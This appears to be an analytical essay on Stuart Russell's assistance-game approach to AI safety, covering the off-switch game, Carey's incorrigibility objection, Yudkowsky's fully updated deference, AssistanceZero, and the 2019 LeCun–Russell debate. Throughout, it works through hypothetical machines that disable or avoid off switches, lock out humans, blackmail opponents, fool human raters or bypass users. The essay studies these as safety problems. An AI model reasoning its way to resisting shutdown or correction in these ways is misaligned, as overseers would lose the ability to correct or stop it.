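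Suppose a household robot is thinking of throwing out a pile of old papers. If they are rubbish, this is worth +10 to the owner. If she needs them, it is worth −10. The robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that they are rubbish. It can throw them out at once without giving her a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait, in which case she can let it go ahead or switch it off. (The numbers here are only an illustration.)

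| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (0.6) | She needs them (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfectly rational owner | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to an owner who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

A perfectly rational owner stops the robot exactly when its action would do harm, so deferring to her is worth 6. That is 4 more than acting at once, and the difference is the value of the information in her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring to a rational human is never worse than the best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They point out that this is exactly analogous to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value.

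The robot therefore leaves the switch alone without needing a separate preference for obedience, because her use of the switch is evidence about the robot's objective. An accidental power cut would provide no such evidence. If she approved plans at random with probability *q*, regardless of what the papers were, deferring would be worth only 2*q*, which is at most 2.

The bottom row of the table allows for the owner making mistakes, at a rate *e*. Deferring beats acting at once only if 6 − 10*e* is more than 2, so *e* must be below 0.4, which here is also the probability that the robot's own plan is wrong. The robot should therefore defer when its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan will defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. If it is certain that the papers are rubbish, it gains nothing by deferring even to a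 perfect owner, and if she might make a mistake, deferring is worse than acting at once.

That is uncomfortable, because a capable machine will presumably grow more confident as it learns, while people will probably go on making mistakes. Sometimes the machine would be right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the machine then has to judge which people are too incompetent to have an off switch, and a superhuman machine might decide that all of us are.

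The paper uses a slightly more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want can't choose a sensible action to propose. In simulations, machines with more uncertainty than the evidence justified were more willing to defer but less useful, and this loss of usefulness was greater when they had more actions to choose from. A company that wants to sell a useful machine may therefore have a reason to make it more confident than is safe.

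### What the proofs assume

By 2022 Russell could list three basic results. Under certain assumptions about its prior, a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people. A robot that is uncertain about their preferences has a non-negative incentive to let them switch it off. Such a robot will also tend to leave alone the parts of the world whose value it does not know. This last result addresses his 2014 warning that a machine will push any variable missing from its objective to an extreme, because a machine that is uncertain whether its objective is complete has a reason to avoid such extremes.

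All three are conditional. "Provably beneficial" means beneficial if the machine's prior and its model of human behaviour are good enough. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what may happen if they aren't. MIRI supported Carey's research.

He imagines that a programmer has made a sign error. In his example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a cautious one is always worth 1. One machine in ten has the error, a plus where there should be a minus, and so values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both numbers are larger than 1, so this machine takes the risky action whatever the human advises and whatever it learns about her. She therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than she can hope to gain in the others. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that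 obeying it would be a mistake.

Carey then tries some repairs. If the programmers hard-wire the machine to obey the switch, the game becomes worth 0.9 to the human, but the machine will avoid situations in which the switch works if it can. If they reward it for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If they try to make it indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, any small benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the machine avoid it. He concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wants a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that still works when the rest of the program is wrong, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it.

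The 10 per cent figure is invented, and a company would probably notice a sign error in testing. But Carey's objection still seems right, because people need an off switch for the errors they didn't notice, and the theorem guarantees nothing if the prior or the reward function contains an error. The objection does not refute the whole approach, and Carey himself thought it quite feasible to describe a machine with such a module in the CIRL framework.

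### A machine that has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI has a different objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an October 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it and includes a short exchange between him and Russell.

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its objective only from the human's decision. The Berkeley paper called this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the household robot can find out for itself whether the papers matter. Its expected payoff is then 6 if it decides for itself, but only 5 if it defers to an owner who errs one time in ten. A robot that expects to be able to find out later therefore has a reason to disable its switch now.

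This does no harm if the machine ends up with the right idea of what people want, but if the idea is wrong, nobody can stop the machine. The blog post describes a machine that considers only three possibilities: people want the universe full of blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It will take great care to find out which option people prefer, but it will never discover that they want none of them.

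Russell replied that such a machine assigns zero probability to the truth, so the example repeats the old point that a machine with a fixed, wrong objective will resist. He added that if the prior excludes people's exact preferences but includes something that gives them 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they will still be far better off than they would be by their own efforts. He also argued that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the machine should ask first unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, in which case nobody needs to object.

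Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which may happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would settle on something far from human values. He argued that even with a perfect rule, people would be unable to switch the machine off, though they would not need to.

The post suggests that their real disagreement is over whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that could not be corrected. Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent does not settle this. He measures closeness by the benefit people would receive, but his own argument about forgotten variables shows that two objectives can look almost the same when written down and lead to very different results. Nobody can check in advance whether a machine's small error will have small or large effects.

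Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty about preferences is not an independent safeguard, since the machine uses the same prior to decide what people want and whether to accept their correction. But this is not a reason to go back to fixed objectives. A machine that is still learning what people want has a reason to accept correction, unlike one with a fixed objective. People could find mistakes while it is learning, though how long that would last is unknown.

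Russell also rejected the complaint that learning preferences only moves the problem up a level. He wrote that if someone has to find the square root of a trillion-digit number, it is real progress to write an algorithm and prove it correct instead of guessing the answer. This is a fair point, but anyone can check a square root by squaring it, and there is no comparable test for a machine's account of what people want.

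### Whose preferences, and whether they are the right target

Russell considers human irrationality a serious research problem. When someone loses a game of chess, a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. Her moves fit that explanation as well as the obvious one, that she wanted to win and played badly. Watching more games won't necessarily help, because a bad player who wants to win may keep making the same moves as a good player who wants to lose. To tell the two players apart, the machine needs a theory of how people think, which gave CHAI a good reason to have a psychologist among its founders.

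A machine can remain unsure of a person's goal even when she is perfectly rational, because one action can be best for more than one goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) deals with this case. Suppose the machine starts out considering two goals equally likely, and the person takes an action that is the single best one for her real goal but only ties for best with a second action under the other goal. After watching her, the machine is still only two-thirds sure of her real goal. She can do better by choosing actions partly for what they will teach the machine, as with the staples, provided the machine interprets them that way.

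Another difficulty is that billions of people have conflicting wishes. "The Off-Switch Game" lets its single human stand for the whole human race, which hides the problem. If throwing out the papers is worth +10 to one member of the household and −10 to another, the outcome depends on who has the switch. Russell asks what a machine should do about people with evil preferences, or people who mainly want more than their neighbours have, and how it should compare the strength of different people's wishes. Economists and moral philosophers were arguing about these questions long before AI. The standard model doesn't avoid them, since anyone who writes down a fixed objective has taken a position on whose wishes count.

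Preferences also change, but the formal game of 2016 treats them as fixed. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. A machine might also influence people so that their preferences become easier to satisfy, as propaganda does. The game's definition excludes this possibility, so its guarantees don't cover it.

Some critics doubt that people have definite preferences for the machine to find. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* argues that humans don't really have utility functions. It describes a day its writer spent writing and deleting drafts while frowning at his keyboard, and questions whether this behaviour revealed his preference. Somebody has to choose the rules a machine uses to infer preferences from such behaviour, and some possible rules would be disastrous.

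Russell can reply that behaviour is only evidence of preferences, and that researchers can extend assistance games to people who don't know their own preferences. This works if people have preferences they haven't discovered, but not if there is no fact about what a person wants until somebody asks. Satisfying preferences may not be enough, either. Russell worries that people will let machines run their civilisation to avoid effort, and that they will design the machines to help them slightly more than is good for them.

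### What later work added

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows, which is least likely to be true when the machine is superhuman. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops this assumption.

In their example, an assistant has some code that will delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is "legacy" (for version 1.0) or "modern" (for version 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0.

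If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any question concerns modern code, and the average rises to 7/4. The best assistant for a perfectly rational user therefore sometimes gives her no chance to switch it off.

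Garber and colleagues found that telling the user more, though a natural fix, sometimes makes the assistant ask less often, because better information can allow a new plan with fewer questions. Giving the assistant less information can have the same effect. If the user can learn everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss, but a limited channel between them may make it defer less.

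The assistant in this example serves the user well by bypassing her, but an observer could not easily tell it from one that bypasses her for bad reasons. Garber and colleagues also note that the original result holds only if asking the human for feedback does not reduce the payoff. With the old papers, the robot would stop asking if a question reduced the payoff by more than 4.

Progress on computing solutions was slow. Before 2025, most of the assistance games that researchers had solved were set in tiny artificial worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, built an assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house from blocks without seeing the plan, and the game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

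PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did badly because most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the human will do and what rewards will follow, and a search program uses those predictions to plan, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in board games.

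A simulated human working alone completed about 71 per cent of the house with 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed about 80 per cent and the human needed 158 actions. With the best version of PPO, they completed 74 per cent and the human needed 191. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions that real people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When AssistanceZero built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

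This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside tiny examples, and the broken block is a small example of the readiness to accept correction that Russell wanted. But the game doesn't test the hardest objections. The goal is an exact arrangement of blocks, the program can measure how far the building is from it, and the researchers trained the assistant on the same kind of houses they used to test it, so its prior was roughly right. Carey and Yudkowsky doubt that a machine's prior about human values will be.

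In July 2026, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* described earlier algorithms, including AssistanceZero, as effective in practice but said that nobody had yet designed learning algorithms that provably play assistance games optimally. It proposed some, including methods for a subclass called communication games. Ten years after the CIRL paper, researchers were still working on this part of Russell's goal of "provably beneficial" AI, even when they assumed the right prior.

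### Large language models

Companies build large language models differently. They train a neural network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. RLHF has something in common with Russell's approach, because the reward function comes from human judgements. But the training then pushes the network towards high scores on that function as if it were correct, as in what Russell calls the standard model.

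According to Laidlaw and colleagues, RLHF may reward answers that only look good, because a model can fool the people who rate it. RLHF also discourages the model from asking what the user meant, because it favours single replies that get high ratings. They propose replacing it with assistance games, in which the payoff depends on what the user really wants, so the model gains nothing from a good rating for bad work. They suggest that in a coding task θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. That is a sensible choice for programming, but it is much harder to say what θ would be when someone asks for advice about a divorce.

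One objection in the Astral Codex Ten post was that the training of a neural network has no natural place to insert uncertainty about human wishes. Russell replied that this is a problem only for systems that rely entirely on deep learning. Programs like AlphaZero also use old-fashioned search, and a later hybrid of this kind, AssistanceZero, can play an assistance game. Yudkowsky accepted that programmers can give a hybrid a clear goal inside an artificial world, but said that nobody knows how to make one pursue real paperclips instead of, say, a certain image on a webcam. AssistanceZero doesn't resolve this problem, because it works in Minecraft, where a program can read the blocks directly.

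Russell predicted in 2022 that AI research would probably swing back over the coming decade towards modular systems based on logic and probability, which would suit his programme much better. The most capable systems still have large neural networks at their core.

Russell's theorems apply to a machine that calculates with explicit probabilities for what people want, like the robot in the off-switch game. A language model can behave similarly by asking questions, expressing doubt and stopping when a user tells it to, and its makers can train it to do so more often. But they do not write such probabilities into it, so they have none to inspect. The model may defer because it has learned something like real uncertainty, or only because its training rewarded deferential answers. In the second case, it might stop deferring in a situation unlike any in its training.

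## The 2019 book, the revised textbook and the replies they drew

Russell published *Human Compatible* in October 2019, after five years of making his case to researchers in talks, essays and conference papers. A year later he and Norvig published a fourth edition of their textbook, which presented the same ideas to students. Several well-known researchers answered him, and one of the arguments took place publicly on Facebook.

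### A book for general readers and specialists

Russell divides the book into three parts. Chapters 1 to 3 explain what intelligence is in people and machines. Chapters 4 to 6 cover the problems intelligent machines might cause, above all the control problem. The last four chapters present his remedy, with its three principles, and the human failings that complicate it. Four appendices explain search, logic, probability and learning for curious readers, so the main text needs no technical background.

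He wrote the book for a general audience, but says in the preface that he also hopes to convince AI specialists to "rethink their fundamental assumptions". It is hard to do both in one book. James McConnachie, reviewing it in *The Times*, found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy. On the blog Slate Star Codex, *Book Review* valued the book partly because its existence showed that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about.

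Russell most wanted specialists to rethink the standard model's assumption of a fixed objective. He wants machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives instead of their own, and he calls the machines' uncertainty about our objectives "a feature, not a bug".

Russell's main evidence that fixed objectives already do harm comes from social media. A program rewarded for clicks can show people things they like to click on, but it can also change them so that their clicks are easier to predict. He thinks that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the program can get more clicks by making its users more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the results.

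The mechanism is plausible, since such an objective does not reward informing people more than manipulating them. But slowly changing someone's mind does not help a program that optimises only for the next click, so Russell's explanation applies only to programs that learn from longer sequences of clicks. The political changes also have many other possible causes, and the objective could be a bad one even if it did not cause the resurgence of fascism.

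### Gorillas and King Midas

Russell has names for two problems that he had been describing for years. One, the gorilla problem, is whether people can build machines more intelligent than themselves without losing control over their own future. Gorillas and humans descend from a now-extinct primate that lived about seven million years ago. Gorillas now have essentially no control over their future because humans became more intelligent, and humans did not need to hate them for this to happen.

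In the fourth edition of the textbook, Russell and Norvig write that if success in AI would lead to machines taking control, perhaps people should stop work on it and give up its benefits. They do not recommend stopping, because people design AI systems. If machines took control, it would be "the result of a design failure", and engineers can look for the cause of such a failure beforehand.

The King Midas problem is named for the king who got the golden touch he had wished for, then regretted it after touching his food, his drink and his family. The god carried out the wish exactly as Midas had made it.

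Russell likes to point out that people in stories about three wishes use the third wish to undo the first two. When he told the Midas story to the Carnegie Council (2020), an American institute for ethics in international affairs, the king died in misery and starvation. In Ovid's version, the god lets Midas wash away his golden touch in a river. Much of the disagreement between Russell and his critics is over whether people could likewise take back a bad objective they had given an AI after seeing what it did.

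### His answers to his colleagues

Russell devotes Chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", to the reasons people give for not worrying. That October, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* printed a version of this material under the title *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. In it he complains that his field has put its effort into "various forms of denial" instead of serious debate.

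Russell thinks some of the arguments he has read or heard at conferences hardly deserve an answer. One is that electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. A third is that no physical quantity can be infinite, so intelligence can't be either. His view of these arguments is easy to accept, but he does not say who made them.

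According to Russell, the most common reply among AI researchers is that people can always switch the machine off. He answers that a superintelligent machine would have thought of this, and that trying to switch it off would be like trying to beat the Go-playing program AlphaGo by "just putting stones on the right squares". The comparison assumes, without showing, that the machine could act on the world outside its task and would have a reason to do so. Even if nobody can beat AlphaGo at Go, anyone can unplug it, because its power supply is not part of the game.

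Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could say that humans are smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. This is one of Russell's best answers because it shows that a machine could be dangerous even if it were worse than people at some things, as long as it was better at the things that confer power.

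Russell was most surprised by a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford. Its panel of researchers wrote that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He fairly complains that the panel gave no argument, but he treats the sentence as a claim that superhuman AI is impossible, when the panel had written "probably" and was talking about a race of robots like those in films.

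Andrew Ng, who developed the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning with Russell, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that when to start work depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. Since governments and companies already spend heavily on more capable AI, he thinks the situation is more like moving the human race to Mars with no plan for what to breathe there. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is too far away to matter, but Ng could still reply that nobody can design safeguards before knowing what kind of AI they are for.

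Several people had said that those who mention AI's risks forget its benefits. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell replies that an uncontrolled risk can destroy the benefits too. As an example, he says that in the two decades from 1991 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate it had reached just before the Chernobyl disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety" in advanced societies to deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell points out that such a culture consists of people who look for possible failures and warn others about them, which Pinker was telling them not to do.

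### Whether tribal loyalty explains the resistance

Russell also explains why he thinks his colleagues resist. Discussing the AI100 report, he writes, "I suspect that the main reason is tribalism", meaning an instinct to defend AI against what look like attacks on it. He finds this odd, because saying that a field can achieve its goals is hardly an attack on it, and he finds it even odder to defend the field by saying that it never will.

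He calls this a suspicion and gives little support for it. He cites no survey or interviews, and infers the motive mainly from how bad the arguments are. Some of the evidence fits. The AAAI panel of 2009 had wanted scientists to reassure the public, and Zuckerberg and Etzioni both spoke as if a person had to be for AI or against it. But LeCun had signed the 2015 letter in favour of safety research and still thought Russell was wrong about the danger. Most of the fellows in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away, which is a reason, good or not, not to be alarmed. Researchers at companies also have a financial interest, which is different from tribal loyalty.

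Press coverage gave AI researchers another reason to dislike the subject of superintelligence. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* retells a story from Russell's book about a meeting where he guessed that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. He stressed that this was strictly off the record. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published his remarks with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots. A researcher who has seen a colleague treated like this may well avoid the subject even without any tribal feeling.

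Critics can easily make the same accusation against Russell's side. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and one of Russell's main critics, wrote in 2022 that to many outsiders AI alignment looks "something like a religion", with revered leaders and devoted disciples (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022). CHAI's closeness to effective altruism makes her charge about as plausible as Russell's. Neither charge helps answer whether a machine with the wrong objective would let people correct it.

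Russell's choice of words probably did not help his case. He calls his colleagues' arguments denial, then ends the article by asking the field to give up "tribal name-calling". In the book he compares his colleagues to a bus driver who heads for a cliff with the human race on board and promises that the bus will run out of petrol first. Tribal loyalty may explain some of the worst arguments he collects, but he has not shown that it is the main reason for the resistance.

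### Whether real intelligence would bring common sense

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book critically in *Nature* that October. He was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He also objected to Russell's example of a machine that asphyxiates humanity while removing acid from the oceans, saying he struggled to find any intelligence in it.

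Mitchell made a similar objection in the *New York Times* at the end of the month. Her article, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (Mitchell, 2019), discusses another of Russell's examples, a climate-control machine that lowers carbon dioxide by reducing the human population to zero. She argues that this machine combines traits that may not go together: general wisdom and social skills far better than people's, the speed and precision of a computer, and a lack of common sense.

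She thinks human intelligence is a tightly integrated system. Emotions, desires, a sense of self and even "irrational" biases may be part of what makes people generally intelligent, in which case nobody could remove them without losing that intelligence. She cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested in 1979 that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. A person's neurons constantly do complex calculations, but nobody can use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might have no better access to its own circuits.

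Likewise, she thinks nobody will "insert" an objective into a generally intelligent machine. In her view, its objectives will develop along with the rest of its mind as it lives in human society, "tempered by the common sense, values and social judgment" that general intelligence requires. She admits she can't prove that intelligence is inseparable from human limitations, but she thinks speculation about superintelligence is no basis for policy until people understand intelligence much better.

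Russell's reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks works as an answer to both critics. Brooks had said that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society for its goals without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell agrees that a program might understand this, but argues that the understanding gives it no reason to stop if its objective gives no weight to those problems. The climate machine, for example, could know that people don't want to die and still have no reason to spare them.

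This rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Russell illustrates it with a self-driving car that, however well it learns to drive, won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. He credits the philosopher David Hume with refuting the opposite view in the eighteenth century. "Refuted" is too strong, since philosophers still argue about whether reason alone can determine what anyone should want. The car is also a weak example against Mitchell, because it isn't generally intelligent.

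Mitchell's claim about how machines will acquire objectives is therefore harder for Russell to answer than Leslie's complaint about stupidity. If engineers can only produce general intelligence by raising a machine in human culture, the machine may adopt human values as well as learn about them. But some humans raised in human culture become tyrants. Her argument gives a reason to expect a machine to have roughly human values, but people have never trusted one another with the power Russell is worried about just because they share such values.

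The language models of 2025 and 2026 learn from a great deal of human writing and pick up much of the ordinary knowledge that Mitchell found missing from Russell's examples. A user who asks one how to restore the atmosphere does not have to specify that people must survive. This makes a disaster caused by misunderstanding look less likely than it did in 2019. It does not refute Russell's reply to Brooks, because a model can describe human values correctly and still act against them if its training rewarded something else.

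Hofstadter's guess has turned out half right. Language models became known for getting long multiplications wrong, although they run on chips that do trillions of calculations a second. But a model can also write a short program to do the multiplication, so its lack of access to its own circuits hardly limits it. Mitchell's forecast that general intelligence would take "many decades, if not centuries" also looks much less likely to be right now, though researchers still disagree over whether any existing machine has it. Russell's main question, whether a machine more capable than people across nearly all domains would keep to their values, remains open.

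### The argument on Facebook

In late September 2019 Yann LeCun, the deep-learning pioneer at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* for Scientific American's blog network. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Animals evolved a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants. AI systems have no such history, so they need not have that instinct. Even among animals, LeCun and Zador write, the desire to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and female elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy.

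They also cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human, as a sign that people can choose a machine's goals. It's a poor example, since many of Asimov's stories are about robots following his laws with unexpected results.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and Russell replied. The Next Web had reported on the exchange by 10 October in *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019). A transcript of the exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, includes contributions from Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, and from Francesca Rossi of IBM.

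Russell said that the survival instinct was irrelevant, and described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. He called the result "a simple mathematical observation", which a little algebra illustrates. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* when it leaves her alone and 1 when it presses the button first. It therefore presses the button whenever *p* is greater than zero, although nobody has given it emotion or instinct.

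LeCun said he understood this but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but so "ridiculously stupid" that they left out the safeguards. In the toy problem, a safeguard is a penalty *c* for pressing the button. Pressing then has an expected payoff of 1 − *c*, and the robot presses only if *p* is greater than *c*. Since *p* can't be more than 1, a penalty of 1 is always enough to stop it, so LeCun was right about this robot.

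But suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door to keep the human away from the switch. The penalty applies only to the button, so the robot locks the door and its expected reward is still 1. Its designers can add a penalty for locking doors, then another for whatever it finds next. Richard Mallah, who joined the discussion on Russell's side, said there were too many such conditions for anyone to list. Russell's real claim was about this list of conditions, and his toy problem does not prove it.

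Zador also challenged the mathematics, arguing that killing people would hardly ever be the best plan because they or their protective robots might fight back. This is a fair objection to the toy problem, which assumes that pressing the button carries no risk. If pressing it brings a probability *r* of failure through retaliation, the robot presses only if *p* is greater than *r*. Russell's claim that it would press however small the chance of being switched off holds only when *r* is zero.

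Zador added that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He meant this as reassurance that machines would not massacre people. Russell, who was arguing that people would lose control of machines, replied that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he was trying to prevent.

LeCun also said the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. That is true, but it could still harm someone who got in its way before then. He proposed building a second machine solely to neutralise a dangerous one, and said it would always win given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Bengio thought Russell's worry would apply to these defensive machines too, since they would carry weapons and might have the wrong objective. LeCun replied that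 they would be more like police, with authority only over machines.

Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered, and mentioned programs that maximise clicks on social media. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent on the site as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this supported his argument, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun said it supported his own, because the company had noticed the problem and changed the objective.

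Russell and LeCun were both right about Facebook, since the company did choose a bad objective and the program did not stop anyone from replacing it. But the example can't show whether a more capable program would have tried to stop them. LeCun assumed that people would always be able to change a machine's objective, which he thought would be much easier than changing people through education and laws. Russell argues that a capable machine has a reason to prevent the change.

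Russell tried to answer this with the example of fossil-fuel companies. LeCun had written that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", and Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. He said that people had created corporations to maximise profit, and that the oil companies had foreseen global warming decades earlier and campaigned successfully against measures that would have limited it. This is a better example than Facebook of something with a bad objective resisting correction. It also counts against Mitchell's argument, because the people who ran those companies had plenty of common sense. LeCun considered it a problem for law and economics that had nothing to do with AI as such.

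LeCun's most serious objection was that nobody yet had a design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. He wrote that until there was one, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that he did not need to know how future machines would work, only that they would pursue fixed objectives more successfully. By 2026 companies were selling AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so LeCun's description of the field is out of date. But he also said that AI systems optimise an objective during training and afterwards carry out their task without regard to that objective. Many language models still work largely this way, so it is less certain that Russell's calculation describes them.

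Near the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective, so people must be able to update it and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change.

Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Neither side had given a number, but if Bengio's figure were right, Russell would have a strong case on LeCun's own terms, because a 0.1 per cent chance of killing nearly eight billion people means almost eight million expected deaths. Bengio also worried that as companies and machines grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. He thought it was not too early to start work, and he liked Russell's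 idea of making machines uncertain about their objectives.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complains that the debaters argued over the wrong question and should have discussed how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy in the real world, given the objectives a machine might plausibly have. Neither a single toy example nor a single working safeguard can answer that. He also doubts that anyone significantly changed their mind.

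### The fourth edition

In February 2020 Russell presented his case at AAAI's annual conference in New York, in a talk called "How Not to Destroy the World with AI". Afterwards the Carnegie Council's interviewer asked whether the proposal had caused tension with other researchers. "I have not heard any pushback that holds together," he answered. That is hard to agree with, because Carey's paper on the programmer's sign error, available since 2017, is a sound objection.

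Russell accepted one complaint as reasonable, that researchers have to keep using the old methods until somebody provides new ones. His example was programs that label photographs, which are usually designed to make as few mistakes as possible, as if all mistakes were equally bad. Google's software showed that they are not when it labelled a human being as a gorilla. With about 20,000 kinds of object to recognise, there are some 400 million possible ways to mistake one kind for another, and nobody has written down how bad each one is. Russell wanted programs that treat the seriousness of each mistake as uncertain, and that ask a person or decline to answer when a mistake might be serious. He said that no such learning algorithms existed yet.

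The fourth edition of the textbook appeared later that year. In the third, Russell and Norvig had left the danger until the closing pages and mostly reported other people's views. In the fourth, they introduce value alignment in the opening chapter and give their own opinion that the standard model is "probably not the right model in the long run".

Russell and Norvig begin with a self-driving car. If safety were its only objective, it should never leave the garage, because every road carries some risk. Its designers have to decide how much risk a journey is worth and how much the car may annoy other drivers or jolt its passenger. In a laboratory they can correct a bad choice by resetting the system and trying again, but they can't do that once the car is on the road. Russell and Norvig then imagine a chess program that can act beyond the board. To improve its chances of winning, it might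 blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent is thinking, or take over extra computers. They call such behaviour a logical consequence of making winning the only objective.

Russell and Norvig admit, however, that nearly all AI research so far has followed the standard model, and that nearly all the technical material in their book does too. They call this "perhaps unfortunate". The exceptions they list are the off-switch result in Chapter 16, assistance games in Chapter 18, inverse reinforcement learning in Chapter 22, and a discussion in Chapter 27 of why human preferences are hard to infer and may not be consistent.

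Their summary overstates the off-switch result. They write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. But a robot that is uncertain only about whether its plan is worth 5 or 10 to its owner has no positive incentive to defer, because she would approve the plan either way. A student who reads only the opening chapter could conclude that uncertainty alone makes a machine safe.

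Whether students learn any of this depends on their lecturers. A lecturer can fill a course with search, planning and machine learning without reaching assistance games, and the students will still spend the term writing programs with fixed objectives. But they are more likely than earlier students to have seen the warning, because it now comes at the start of the book.

The BBC invited Russell to give the 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks that the philosopher Bertrand Russell (no relation) began in 1948. Stuart Russell called his four lectures "Living with Artificial Intelligence". He titled the first "The Biggest Event in Human History", a line from his 2013 Beijing slides. The next two were about warfare and the economy, and the last was about how people might live with machines that outperform them at almost everything.

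## From persuading researchers to calling for legal limits, 2022 to 2026

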